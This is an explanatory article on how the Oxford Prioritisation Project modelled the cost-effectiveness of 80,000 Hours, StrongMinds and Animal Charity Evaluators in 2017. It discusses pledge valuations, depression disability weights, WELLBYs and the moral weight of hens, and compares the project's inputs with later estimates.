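# The Oxford Prioritisation Project's models of 80,000 Hours, StrongMinds and Animal Charity Evaluators

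## The project, its shortlist and its way of modelling

The Oxford Prioritisation Project was a group of volunteer students at the University of Oxford who spent January to May 2017 deciding which organisation should get a £10,000 grant. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to ask how money or a career can do the most good. Tom Sittler directed the Project and Jacob Lagerros was its secretary. The group published 38 blog posts, and its leaders later singled out four cost-effectiveness models as the valuable part of its work. A cost-effectiveness model uses a chain of estimates to calculate how much good a donation does. The four models covered 80,000 Hours, StrongMinds, Animal Charity Evaluators and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team gave the money to 80,000 Hours.

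The £10,000 came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement's local groups. The January issue of the EA Newsletter (2017) announced the goal as spending it "in the way that will have the greatest positive impact", without limiting it to one kind of problem, so work on global health had to compete with work on preventing human extinction. Lagerros and Sittler mention in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, their own account of what went right and wrong, that Owen Cotton-Barratt, who advised the team, could veto the final choice if the group went badly off course, though he told them he would have been reluctant to do so.

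The project took far more work than a £10,000 grant alone would justify. Sittler estimated that he spent about 500 focused hours and at least 200 less focused ones, and Lagerros estimated 100, or about one hour of the two leaders' work for every £12.50 granted. But the leaders offered the grant partly because they hoped that real money would keep discussion honest. They also wanted to publish the kind of detailed reasoning that few donors write down, train future researchers, and find out whether student groups elsewhere could copy the format.

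### Why the leaders wanted numbers

The Project grew out of its leaders' complaint that effective altruists produced too many "considerations" and too little "weighing". Lagerros and Sittler define a consideration as a new fact or line of reasoning that should shift a person's view in some direction, other things being equal. For example, the large number of farm animals counts in favour of animal charities, but by an unstated amount. A weighing argument estimates how much each known consideration matters and combines them into an overall view. The leaders thought considerations were more common because they are more novel and need fewer questionable judgement calls. To make a grant, somebody has to do this weighing.

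Max Dalton of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who also advised the team, was not convinced. In a comment on a draft of the review, he argued that weighing tends to change people's views less, partly because they mostly do it when choosing between two good options. He held this view tentatively, and the leaders agreed that reasonable people could differ. One team member's recollection gives Dalton some support. The member felt all along that the team was almost certain to pick a decent charity and could hardly waste the £10,000.

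That reassurance assumes that decent charities do similar amounts of good per pound. If one does ten times as much as another, choosing correctly between them is worth more than most new insights about either. Nobody can tell whether the gap is that large without comparing them.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities also makes a more practical case for models in *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund*. It argues that a donor who compares causes without a model must keep moral weights, attitudes to risk, empirical guesses and a decision rule in mind at once and apply them consistently to every option, and that in practice people cannot do this and fall back on whatever is salient. With a model, anyone can change one input and see how the allocation changes. The Oxford team's experience fits this argument. Lagerros and Sittler found that disagreements went better when members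 had to name the model input they would change, and that everyone, including the less experienced, made much more progress once modelling began. They advised any successor to start building models on the first day.

### How four organisations reached the shortlist

Modelling began late, though, because the first half of the plan failed. The team was supposed to search widely, then systematically shortlist the organisations with the highest expected impact. The leaders had picked its members using an online form that asked for a CV, a rough estimate of the total length of waterslides in the United States, and a research question with a plan for answering it. When the leaders met the successful applicants, they realised they had overestimated how much many of them knew. Several weeks of short presentations and assigned reading made little difference.

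Attendance then began to slip. Some members had health or family problems, others lost motivation, and by the end four of the nine had dropped out. From about the halfway point, the leaders put most of their effort into keeping the group from dissolving. They gave up on the systematic search and chose four organisations without the team. They based the choice partly on hunches about expected impact and partly on how much anyone would learn from modelling each one. They called the result "highly subjective and under-justified".

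The models could rank only four organisations, and a fifth might have beaten all of them. But the team had shrunk, and it could still finish this narrower task. It built the models in the last few weeks. Lagerros thought that one session of about six hours, in which the team settled the final inputs, may have been worth as much as the first few weeks of the Project combined.

The four finalists had little in common:

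- **80,000 Hours** gave career advice to people who wanted their work to do good. Todd (2015), in *80,000 Hours*, describes research carried out in Oxford, one-on-one coaching and community building. It did not lack for backers: the June issue of the EA Newsletter (2017) reported a grant of $1.125 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder, beside which £10,000 is a small sum.
- **StrongMinds** ran group therapy for people with depression in Africa. Of the four, it had the most direct link between a donation and a person who benefits.
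- **Animal Charity Evaluators** recommended animal charities to donors, so its effect depended on where other people then gave. For 2017 as a whole, Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that it had influenced at least 1,915 donors. Among the 1,540 who gave directly to individual recommended charities, nine people supplied about three quarters of the $5.4 million.
- **MIRI** did technical research meant to reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence. In MIRI's own newsletter, Bensinger (2017), in *June 2017 Newsletter*, listed the Oxford model as one of MIRI's work as "an existential risk intervention", meaning an attempt to make human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster less likely.

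Animal Charity Evaluators replaced the Good Food Institute, which was on the original shortlist. According to Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Good Food Institute* (2016), the institute steered entrepreneurs and scientists towards start-ups making plant-based meat or growing meat from cells, advised those companies, and worked on policy so that they could compete on equal terms with animal farming. The Oxford team announced that it had made the substitution because the institute's impact had proved too difficult to understand. The impact would indeed have been hard to model, because it depends on whether products then still in development would displace ordinary meat, how soon, and how much the institute would speed this up.

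A reader of the announcement called the swap a good example of measurability bias, the tendency to favour what is easy to measure over what does the most good. The reader sympathised, since it is hard to award a prize based on hunches, but thought the movement should look for ways to avoid this bias.

The charge correctly describes the swap. The team dropped the institute because they could not model it, but an option that is hard to model can still be the best use of £10,000. They could have kept it and given a wide, honest range of uncertainty. The leaders' second criterion also favoured options for a reason other than what a grant might achieve, since it concerned what the team might learn from modelling them.

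The shortlist as a whole does not fit the charge well, because a team that simply wanted easy cases would not have kept MIRI. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's work challenging to assess, and had recommended a $500,000 grant despite "strong reservations" about the research. Choosing Animal Charity Evaluators did not remove the difficulty either. A recommendation to donors is worth only as much as the recommended charities achieve, so somebody still has to estimate what animal advocacy accomplishes. It is impossible to say whether the substitution changed the outcome, because the team had no figure for the Good Food Institute to compare with the winner's.

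### How a cost-effectiveness model works

The simplest version of such a model uses one number for each step and multiplies them together. But the modeller seldom knows any of these numbers well, so a probability distribution replaces each one, giving a range of possible values and how likely each value is.

For example, suppose a hypothetical clinic receives £1,000, and each of three inputs is equally likely to be low or high.

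| Step (invented figures) | Low | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the clinic treats with £1,000 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Share of them who recover only because of the clinic | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Years of healthy life each such person gains | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The second row contains the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the charity. Some patients would have got better anyway or found help elsewhere, so the clinic can't take credit for them. The third row uses the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), the standard unit in health economics. The World Health Organization defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health, so a charity does good by averting DALYs.

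Multiplying the averages gives 15 × 0.4 × 1 = 6 DALYs averted per £1,000. Two values for each of three inputs make eight equally likely combinations, and their products are 1, 2, 3, 3, 6, 6, 9 and 18. No input varies by more than a factor of three, yet the best case is eighteen times the worst. The average is still 6, but half of the combinations give 3 or less, and the largest accounts for more than a third of the expected benefit. Multiplying many uncertain quantities usually produces a similar distribution, with mostly modest results and a few very large ones that raise the average.

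The average also depends on whether the inputs are correlated. If the patients least likely to recover without help also have the most to gain, high values in the second and third rows will tend to occur together. If they always do, the average rises from 6 to 7.5, even though the entries in the table are the same.

Real inputs have too many possible combinations to list, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies the values along the chain and records the answer, then repeats this many thousands of times. The recorded answers form a distribution with an average, a median and a spread. Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effect on well-being, also uses the method so that it can treat inputs as distributions where analysts often state single numbers.

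The spread matters when ranking charities. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, the charity evaluator GiveWell reports Noah Haber's criticism that it typically doesn't publish uncertainty ranges. His concern is the optimizer's curse, which is that anyone who picks the charities with the highest estimated value will tend to pick ones whose value was overestimated. Noisier estimates are more likely to be far too high, so ranking on single figures favours the charities that people understand least.

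A year before the Project finished, Michael Dickens, who had built a spreadsheet for comparing causes, proposed one remedy in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*. He suggested starting with a prior, a distribution for how cost-effective a charity is likely to be before anyone looks at its evidence. The modeller then updates the prior on the evidence, and updates it more when the evidence is robust. The Oxford team also used a prior, and it had a large effect on how MIRI fared.

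Two charities still can't be compared if their models end in different outcomes. The team's four models dealt with career changes, recovered patients, better-off animals and a slightly smaller chance of extinction, so the team converted all of these into one common unit. Lagerros and Sittler name neither that unit nor the modelling software in their review. DALYs alone would work for StrongMinds but not for a charity that helps hens. A unit that covers both needs an exchange rate between a year of an animal's life and a year of a person's, and one that also covers MIRI needs a value for people who may never be born. These rates are moral judgements, but they multiply the result like any other input, so a tenfold disagreement about one of them changes a charity's estimate tenfold.

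## The 80,000 Hours model: valuing career changes as donations

A career lasts for decades, and nobody can observe the one a person would otherwise have had, so career changes are awkward things to put into a model. The Oxford team did not try to value careers directly. In the Oxford Prioritisation Project's *A model of 80,000 Hours*, it priced each change as if the person had promised to give away a tenth of their income, and then estimated how much good that money would do:

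good done per £1 = (career changes ÷ spending) × (donations per career change) × (good done per £1 donated)

The figures for career changes and spending came from 80,000 Hours' records. The figure for donations per change came from Giving What We Can (GWWC), an organisation that asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Both 80,000 Hours and a critic of the model used the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a bednet charity, as a benchmark for what the donations achieve.

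### Counting career changes

80,000 Hours recorded a "significant plan change" when someone told its staff that the organisation had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. The person did not need to have changed jobs yet.

From October 2015, staff also scored each change 0.1, 1 or 10 for the extra good they expected from it. 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* gives typical cases. A change scored 0.1 usually involved someone moving to build skills, with no clear plan to use them on pressing problems. Taking the GWWC pledge scored 1, as did moving into policy or research on a pressing problem. A change scored 10 if, largely because of 80,000 Hours, someone had gone to work somewhere like GiveWell, started giving more than $100,000 a year, or become a major advocate of effective causes. The sum of the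 scores is the number of impact-adjusted plan changes.

According to 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes*, that number was 910.9 for January to November 2016, from about 1,400 people. The charity spent £228,080 over the same months, so each impact-adjusted change cost £250, down from £691 in 2015. Staff gave 32 people a score of 10 in 2015 and 2016. They were fewer than one in fifty of the people counted but account for about a quarter of the points.

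The £250 figure leaves out the money that staff could have earned and donated in other jobs. *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?* (80,000 Hours, 2016) suggested £500 to allow for that, and used £1,000 for the organisation's whole history. Staff also estimated that their work from earlier years would have produced about 30 impact-adjusted changes a month in 2016 without any new work. Excluding those changes raises the £250 to about £390. But staff thought it was a larger error to leave out the changes that their 2016 work would produce after the year ended.

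### Pricing each change as a pledge

The team set one impact-adjusted change equal to one pledge, which had some basis because 80,000 Hours used a pledge as its standard example of a change that scores 1. GWWC valued a pledge at $73,000 (£58,000) in extra donations to top charities, after allowing for dropouts, money that pledgers would have given anyway, and the years before the money arrives.

But most of the changes were not pledges. When 80,000 Hours took a random sample of 30 people with a score of 1, only seven had taken the pledge. Five were heading for policy work, three were joining companies to build skills, and two were learning to program. Across all scores, pledgers accounted for 13% of the impact-adjusted changes in 2016.

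80,000 Hours was much more cautious in its own analysis, counting only the donations of the 13%, which comes to £7,540 per impact-adjusted change. With the same pledge value, the Oxford method gives £58,000, nearly eight times as much. The lower figure surely understates the value of 80,000 Hours' work as a whole, since it leaves out people who went into research or policy. The Oxford figure is right only if the scores are right, and those were staff members' guesses.

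The pledge value is also an average dominated by a few large donors. 80,000 Hours reported that the top 10% of donors gave about 75% of the money from GWWC's pledgers. The other 90% therefore gave about 28% of the overall average per person, or roughly $20,000 if that average is $73,000. Yet someone from 80,000 Hours later described a typical 1 as a pledger whose expected donations were at the median, and the biggest donors received 10s. The team probably valued ordinary pledgers at an average raised by the biggest donors, then valued the biggest donors at ten times that average.

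The team measured career changes in donations and put no direct value on work to reduce existential risk, although 80,000 Hours thought such work especially important. Of the 32 people rated 10, half had gone to effective altruist organisations, eight were large donors, three worked on AI safety and one was studying machine learning. Someone replying for 80,000 Hours said that most of the 32 were focused on existential risk or on "meta-charity" (organisations that raise money or find people for other charities).

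The model's author expected 80,000 Hours to beat MIRI anyway, because it also produced safer global health donations, which the team's prior favoured. The author later agreed that the team should have modelled the different kinds of change separately.

### Is a 10 worth half a million dollars?

One reader calculated that the model valued each career change rated 10 at more than $500,000 in donations, which puts a single pledge above $50,000. Published values for a pledge were in that range but differed. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) valued 115 pledges at about £5 million, or roughly $55,000 each, but it used $73,000 elsewhere in the same month.

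The reader found $500,000 implausible. A student could get a score of 10 by announcing a plan to become a major advocate of effective causes, which did not seem as valuable as donating that much to AMF today.

80,000 Hours replied that the average is what counts, and that a few outliers can raise it a great deal. It said that some of the 10s would probably give millions within a few years, and that the Global Priorities Project, a research group it had helped to start and staff, might have done as much good as $100 million given to AMF. One result of that size, spread over 32 people, is worth over $3 million each even if the other 31 achieve nothing, but the average then depends almost entirely on one case. The British government had redirected £2.5 billion of aid spending as the group had recommended, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged in its annual review that it did not know how far the group's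 work had been necessary.

The reply also included a personal judgement that work on existential risk and meta-charity is at least five times as cost-effective as AMF, so $100,000 from one of these people would be enough. Anyone who accepts this has to raise their estimate for MIRI too.

The reader answered that if the value comes from outliers, the team should estimate the outliers directly rather than assume they would give ten times as much as a pledger. 80,000 Hours said this was the main way it thought about its impact, though it still saw some use in the other approach. The reader was right. Three of the people 80,000 Hours had counted expected to give more than $100 million each over their lifetimes, and none had yet made significant donations. A model could include those three with a probability that each follows through, and anyone could then dispute that probability, which they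 can't do with a score of 10.

### Sensitivity, spread and credit

The same reader wanted the team to show how much the result changed with its assumptions, especially the value of a pledge. 80,000 Hours agreed, but replied that several partly independent arguments, set out in its 2016 analysis, supported its cost-effectiveness. For that analysis, it asked 20 of its largest donors how much of their giving was due to 80,000 Hours. The 15 who answered attributed £675,723 of past donations and about £6.1 million of expected donations in 2017–2019 to it. 80,000 Hours also claimed £1.4 million for its influence on Founder's Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to donate part of what they make from selling their companies. It guessed that 1% of the money promised would reach strong charities only because of 80,000 Hours. It also took credit for speeding up the creation of Animal Charity Evaluators,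 which had begun as a project inside 80,000 Hours.

These arguments overlap. 80,000 Hours estimated that 50–70% of the large donors' money was already in the pledge figures. Past donations alone came to less than half of its total costs of £1.5 million, so the case depends heavily on what people said they would do next. The grant from Open Philanthropy is not an independent check either, because Open Philanthropy (2017) lists the same analysis and plan-change updates among its sources. 80,000 Hours was 90% confident that giving to it had so far been more effective than giving to GiveWell's recommended charities. Even if that was true, the Oxford team could still lack a usable estimate of how much more effective it had been.

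Another reader complained that the team had given a career change the same spread of possible values as a pledge, as well as the same average. This reader had looked at some of the 10s and judged a few less valuable than a pledge. 80,000 Hours conceded that the spread should be wider.

The reader also asked why 80,000 Hours got full credit for every change. The reply was that GWWC had already adjusted the value of a pledge for what would have happened anyway, and that 80,000 Hours did not count everyone it had influenced to pledge. This answers only part of the objection, because GWWC's adjustment of about 50% came from asking pledgers what they would have given if GWWC had never existed, not whether they would have pledged without 80,000 Hours. Staff did ask pledgers that second question, and left out those who said they would have pledged soon anyway. For the other 87% of impact-adjusted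 changes, the adjustment depended on people's own accounts and the staff's scoring.

Those accounts may have been generous. In 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, which covers 107 changes up to December 2013, staff thought they were more likely to have overstated their influence than understated it. About a quarter of the people who changed plans knew the staff personally. The large donors, when asked for a percentage, attributed 29% of their past giving to 80,000 Hours. In a later review, 80,000 Hours (2019) acknowledged that it was only partly responsible even for changes that would not have happened without it, since other people's efforts had also been necessary. If every organisation involved takes full credit for the same person, the total credit exceeds the person's actual impact.

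80,000 Hours' 2016 analysis lists Owen Cotton-Barratt and Max Dalton, who both advised the Oxford team, among the people the organisation influenced. Lagerros and Sittler estimated that the two spent no more than about 20 hours in total on the Project.

### What another £10,000 would buy

Dividing past career changes by past spending gives the average effect of a pound, but the team had to decide where to give an extra £10,000. The team argued that 80,000 Hours could use new money to attract more experienced staff, who would be more productive, so the next pound would do more good than the average one. A reader objected that better staff also cost more, and that if the charity had such a good opportunity, it could already have paid for it by cutting its weaker activities.

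80,000 Hours agreed with the reader. It had reached the higher end of its fundraising target, so it expected extra money to do somewhat less good than earlier donations. The money might let it grow faster. Otherwise, it would need to raise less in early 2018, and the donor who gave less as a result might well be Open Philanthropy. In that case, the students' £10,000 would mostly free up £10,000 for Open Philanthropy to spend on something else, whose value a model of 80,000 Hours cannot estimate.

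80,000 Hours also thought that most of the value of a donation came from the chance that the organisation would grow ten or a hundred times larger, which a yearly ratio does not capture. The reader too thought that growth could outweigh everything else, and asked the team to analyse it at least in words.

### A much smaller pledge

The estimate for 80,000 Hours depends heavily on the value given to a Giving What We Can pledge. In its impact evaluation for 2023–2024, Giving What We Can valued a new pledge at about $15,000 in 2024 dollars, crediting $10,000 to whoever persuades the person to pledge and $5,000 to its own work in keeping pledgers involved. Using $15,000 in the Oxford model cuts the value of a 10 from over $500,000 to $150,000, and lowers the estimate for 80,000 Hours by at least 70% before any adjustment for the prior. $10,000 may be the fairer input, since 80,000 Hours does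 the persuading, and would make that cut at least 80%.

The table shows donations raised per £1 spent, using both pledge values and 80,000 Hours' three cost figures. These cost figures may differ from the Oxford team's inputs.

| Cost per impact-adjusted change | Every change a $73,000 pledge | Every change a $15,000 pledge | Actual pledgers only, $73,000 | Actual pledgers only, $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
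| £250 | 232 | 48 | 30 | 6.2 |
| £500 | 116 | 24 | 15 | 3.1 |
| £1,000 | 58 | 12 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

80,000 Hours raises more than it spends in every cell, but the largest return is about 150 times the smallest. Treating all career changes as pledges affects the return even more than the choice of pledge value does.

The estimate fell from $73,000 to $15,000, but the old figure may have been right for its time. The old figure covered people who joined between 2009 and 2014, and the research group CEARCH found in GWWC's data that earlier pledgers give more. The people 80,000 Hours recruited may also have been richer than most, because it encouraged well-paid careers as a way to donate. The two estimates used different methods, and GWWC warns that its newer results are sensitive to its approach. Inflation, however, makes the real drop larger than it looks, since a 2024 dollar buys less than a 2016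 one. There is good reason to trust the later evaluation more for a pledge made today, because it had more years of evidence on how many pledgers stop giving, a problem GWWC highlighted.

### Measuring 80,000 Hours since 2017

The plan change was still the key measure in 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), but that year staff added scores of 100 and 1,000, which let them count outliers more directly. Its review of 2021 and 2022 instead reported podcast listening time, clicks on job adverts, one-to-one calls and hours spent on the website. In its next review, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported total "engagement hours" with its content, which grew by 30% between 2022 and 2024. In March 2025 it announced a focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

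The pledge conversion would now fit 80,000 Hours poorly, because the organisation no longer aims mainly at pledges and an hour of watching its videos has no standard value in donations. A commenter on the 2025 review put its 2024 costs at $10.4 million, or $18 per engagement hour. At $10,000 a pledge, it would have needed to prompt about 1,040 pledges that year to raise as much as it spent, compared with the 115 it tracked in 2016 on a far smaller budget. A model of 80,000 Hours today would have to estimate how many engagement hours lead someone into work on AI risk, and the value of that work.

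## The StrongMinds and Animal Charity Evaluators models

StrongMinds treats people directly, so modelling it does not require guessing what somebody else will do with a career or a salary. It also had early supporters on the team. When members ranked possible grantees in February 2017, Lovisa Tengberg and Konstantin Sietzy each wrote a defence of StrongMinds, although Sietzy briefly moved MIRI to the top. Sittler reported in *Oxford Prioritisation Project: Version 0* that StrongMinds and MIRI tied for first among the members who had written up their reasoning. Sittler then asked everyone to choose a measure of impact for their favourite charity and build a very simple model of it from memory, without the internet.

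Lagerros and Sittler's review lists no inputs for the final version of either the StrongMinds or the Animal Charity Evaluators model. But other people modelled both charities before and after the team did, and their estimates show which inputs matter most.

### From a therapy group to a DALY

Interpersonal psychotherapy treats depression by addressing problems in the person's life that often accompany it, such as a death, a conflict at home or isolation. In the group version, people with depression meet regularly and help each other with these problems. According to StrongMinds, the World Health Organization recommends it as a first choice for treating depression where resources are scarce. StrongMinds uses no antidepressants and keeps the price down by having community health workers lead the groups. In late 2017, treatment cost about $110 per patient.

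A simple model of the charity needs three more numbers:

DALYs averted per $1 = (share of patients who recover because of the therapy × disability weight of depression × years the benefit lasts) ÷ cost per patient

The disability weight is a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (a state as bad as being dead). Each year with a condition weighted 0.65 counts as the loss of 0.65 years of healthy life.

StrongMinds has reported that over 80% of its patients were free of depression when therapy ended. The formula can't use that figure directly, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst and some of them would have recovered anyway. Estimating how many recovered because of therapy requires a comparison with similar people who got none.

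An analyst advising a wealthy donor had already modelled StrongMinds and put the cost at about $650 per DALY, falling to $400 as the charity grew. The team asked for a more recent or complete version of the model. They also asked which inputs had come from StrongMinds and which the analyst had estimated, and how. The distinction matters because a charity's own figures and an outsider's estimates are likely to be wrong in different ways.

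### How bad is depression?

The team made its request in a discussion thread where the analyst had been arguing with someone who had drafted a paper on mental health. That person had written that depression and anxiety were 10 to 18 times worse than people think. The analyst asked what that could mean if severe depression already had a weight of 0.65. Multiplying the weight by ten gives 6.5, which makes a year of severe depression six and a half times as bad as a year of being dead. Dividing the remaining value of 0.35 by ten instead makes a year with severe depression worth 0.035 healthy years, so one healthy year would be worth nearly 30 years of severe depression. The analyst thought the first reading was implausible and the second a stretch.

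The author was instead comparing depression with other health conditions. The claim came from a paper by Dolan and Metcalfe, in which people were willing to give up about 15% of their remaining life to be rid of "some difficulty walking", and the same amount to be rid of moderate anxiety or depression. But compared with people who had difficulty walking, people who actually had moderate anxiety or depression reported a loss of life satisfaction ten times as large and a loss in day-to-day mood 18 times as large. The author's explanation was that people imagining a limp think about the limp, while people who have one get used to it and mostly think about other things. Depression is harder to get used to, so on a scale based on happiness it might keep a weight of around 0.8 while a minor mobility problem drops to 0.08.

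This is a good reason to distrust weights based on what people imagine. But it strengthens the case for StrongMinds less than a factor of ten suggests, because the weight for severe depression starts at 0.65 and can't go far above 1 unless the condition is worse than death. The table shows the cost per DALY if treatment costs $110 per patient and 30% of patients recover because of the therapy. The 30% figure is invented. The 0.2 column represents a milder depression, and the last column uses the analyst's extreme reading.

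| Benefit lasts | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.65 | Weight 0.965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $3,667 | $1,128 | $760 |
| 1 year | $1,833 | $564 | $380 |
| 3 years | $611 | $188 | $127 |

Raising the weight from 0.65 to the extreme value cuts the cost by only a third. The severity of patients' depression and how long they stay well matter much more. The analyst called the effect of therapy between one and ten years after treatment the model's most uncertain assumption, because there was hardly any evidence about it.

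Lowering the weights of physical conditions would make StrongMinds look better next to a charity that treats those conditions, but it would not change the comparison with bednets. The author had compared depression treatment, at about $1,000 per DALY, with malaria prevention, at about $100, and expected a happiness-based scale to close the gap. The analyst pointed out that the malaria figure counted only the deaths of young children. At roughly $3,500 per death averted and 50 years of life gained, a DALY costs about $70, regardless of how bad an illness feels. The author accepted that the estimate was probably a miscalculation and that a proper comparison would also need a view on how bad it is to die. On the analyst's figures, a DALY from StrongMinds cost six to nine times as much as one from bednets.

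### Later estimates for StrongMinds

The most detailed work since then has come from Happier Lives Institute, which measures benefits in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. The institute's *The WELLBY* defines one as a one-point rise in wellbeing on a 0–10 scale, for one person for one year. People rate their own lives, so researchers don't need to ask the public to imagine being depressed.

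In its early work, the Happier Lives Institute estimated that StrongMinds was about ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. It found that eight to ten weeks of therapy cost $170 per person and had a slightly larger effect than a $1,000 cash transfer.

Critics thought the evidence too thin for such a strong conclusion. *StrongMinds should not be a top-rated charity (yet)* objected that the charity had "made limited effort to be quantitative in their self-evaluation" and had not kept monitoring patients after treatment. StrongMinds says its results last for two years. Another critic examined how the institute had combined its sources. The institute had given a weight of 13%, the joint highest among five pieces of direct evidence, to a StrongMinds trial with an effect of 1.72 standard deviations, a very large effect for a psychological treatment.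 The institute's own table listed the trial's quality as "unknown", apparently because StrongMinds had shared only the results and some supporting details.

GiveWell reviewed the institute's case and guessed that StrongMinds was about 25% as cost-effective as the grants GiveWell could otherwise make. It reached that figure by making several subjective adjustments. It found little evidence for how large they should be, and thought a wide range of answers was possible.

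In *Talking through depression*, the institute then lowered its estimate of the benefit from 62 to 30 WELLBYs per $1,000, with a 95% interval from 15 to 75. Using five randomised trials instead of two, it also lowered its estimate of how much each family member in the household gains, from 38% to 16% of the patient's gain. For a patient who lives with four other people, that change alone reduces the total benefit from 2.52 to 1.64 times the patient's own gain, a fall of 35%. The simple DALY formula leaves out families, so adding even the lower family benefit would raise an estimate based on that formula.

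The new review did not settle how long the benefit lasts. Its studies measured the effect an average of 0.37 years (between four and five months) after therapy ended. The institute's estimate of any benefit beyond the first year depends on a few long follow-ups and an assumption about how quickly the effect fades.

In a later version, the Happier Lives Institute began with 128 studies and removed 46 because its collaborators at Oxford had rated them at high risk of bias. It also dropped effect sizes above two standard deviations. This keeps extreme results from distorting the average, though an effect of 1.72 would still be included.

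*The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, November 2024) combines trials of psychotherapy across low- and middle-income countries, studies of the charities' own kinds of programme, and before-and-after data from the charities. The analysis adjusts the evidence for problems of validity, then weights each source and merges them into one estimate. The choice of weights can matter a great deal. For example, if the general trials imply a benefit of 1.0 and a trial of the charity's own programme implies 0.2, equal weights give 0.6, but giving the charity's trial a weight of only 10% gives 0.92. The Unjournal, which organises independent reviews of research, reviewed the analysis in June 2025, and the institute describes the verdict as very positive.

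These results cannot go directly into the Oxford model, because they are in WELLBYs and a DALY has no agreed value in WELLBYs. At a workshop on the subject, only five of eight respondents offered a number. Michael Plant of Happier Lives Institute refused on principle because the evidence gives different answers for different conditions, and his colleague Joel McGuire wanted separate rates for mental and physical health. The estimate of 30 WELLBYs per $1,000 would come to $167 per DALY if one DALY were worth 5 WELLBYs, and $333 if it were worth 10. Both are lower than the earlier model's $400 to $650, so the later evidence does not suggest that a model using those figures was unfair to StrongMinds. But at 10 WELLBYs per DALY, the lower end of the institute's interval gives $667, slightly above the earlier model's range.

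The programme has also changed since 2017. It used to focus on women, but StrongMinds' founder, Sean Mayberry, said in the interview *We're not in love with the model* (Kantor, 2025) that it now treats people aged 12 and over. Adolescents may respond differently from the women in the earlier groups, so an estimate for one group may not hold for the other.

### From money moved to animals

A model of Animal Charity Evaluators looks more like the one for 80,000 Hours, because it also has to put a value on other people's donations:

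human-equivalent years per £1 = (donations moved ÷ spending) × (extra animal-years improved per £1 moved) × (human years per animal-year)

"Money moved" means donations that go to a charity because an evaluator recommended it. In 2021, Animal Charity Evaluators had a budget of over $1 million and granted or influenced over $10 million. That is roughly ten dollars for every dollar spent, before subtracting what donors would have given without the recommendation. A reader of the Oxford models argued that even after ten years, nobody would know whether the evaluator had moved the money or whether donors would have given it to animal charities anyway.

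The second input is just as hard to get. In *Some updates to our charity evaluation process* (2019), Animal Charity Evaluators explained that since 2014 it had modelled each charity's programmes to estimate how many animals it spared per dollar. The same problems kept recurring, and in 2019 it replaced the fully quantitative models with a more qualitative comparison of what a charity spent and what it achieved. Anyone who wanted a published figure for animals helped per dollar in spring 2017 had to use the kind of estimate that the evaluator later abandoned.

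Animal Charity Evaluators has since published numerical analyses again, with ranges. It explained why the range for one group, Shrimp Welfare Project, was narrower than others. The project works directly with farmers, so it can track how many shrimp live on the farms involved. The analysts also used single numbers or narrow ranges for other inputs, such as how long the improvement lasts, which they based on the lifespan of the electrical stunners. Counting shrimp on the farms is a good reason for a narrower range, but entering a single number is a good reason only if the analysts know the value that precisely.

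### Converting hens into people

The team's common unit was the human-equivalent well-being-adjusted life year, or HEWALY, and one reader asked how it did the "human equivalent" part.

Wahl's *ACE vs. GiveWell* compares the units directly. Animal Charity Evaluators' models ended in a reduction in years of factory farming, which seemed to Wahl roughly comparable to a DALY. But treating the two as equal gives a year of a farmed animal's life the same weight as a year of a person's.

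Open Philanthropy's 2016 figures show how much depends on that weight. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to get companies to stop using caged hens spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, one dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years. Open Philanthropy compared this with top charities for people, whose cost works out to about $100 per year of human life.

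| Value of a hen-year in human years | Human-equivalent years per $100 | Compared with top charities for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 times as good |
| 1/10 | 1,000 | 1,000 times as good |
| 1/100 | 100 | 100 times as good |
| 1/10,000 | 1 | equal |
| 1/100,000 | 0.1 | a tenth as good |

Biologists can determine whether hens have the nerves and behaviour that go with pain, and may learn something about how intense the pain is. But two people who agree about everything a hen feels can still disagree about whether her suffering matters as much as the same suffering in a person, or whether a person's plans and relationships give a human year extra value. These are moral disagreements, and more data on campaigns will not resolve them.

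A team that has to produce one ranking still needs to pick a number or a distribution. A wide distribution reflects uncertainty better than a single value, but it lets the highest weights dominate the average. If someone thinks 1/10 and 1/10,000 are equally likely, the average is just over 1/20, which is about half the first weight but about 500 times the second.

### What the animal model left out

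A reader who had built a separate model of Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) objected that the Oxford team had counted only the value of moving money among top charities. The reader's model also included new money for those charities and the research that ACE funded.

The difference can be large. Suppose the evaluator moves $5 for each dollar it spends, and the charity it recommends produces 100 hen-years per dollar. If the donors would otherwise have supported an animal charity producing 60, the gain is 5 × 40 = 200 hen-years for each dollar the evaluator spends. If that charity were as good as the recommended one, the gain would be zero. If the donors would otherwise have given nothing to effective charities, the gain is 5 × 100 = 500.

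The reader was right that leaving out new donations understates the evaluator's impact. Counting all the money as new would have overstated it, because people who look up advice on animal charities probably already intend to give to one. The team could have estimated the share of new money. In this example, a share of 20% raises the result from 200 to 260. Research is harder to include because its value depends on whether better evidence later changes what donors or charities do, but leaving it out treats that value as zero.

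The conversion between species would matter more than any of these changes. The choice between old and new money changes the example's result by a factor of 2.5, while moving the weight of a hen-year from 1/10 to 1/100 changes it by a factor of 10.

### Can donors rely on the recommendations?

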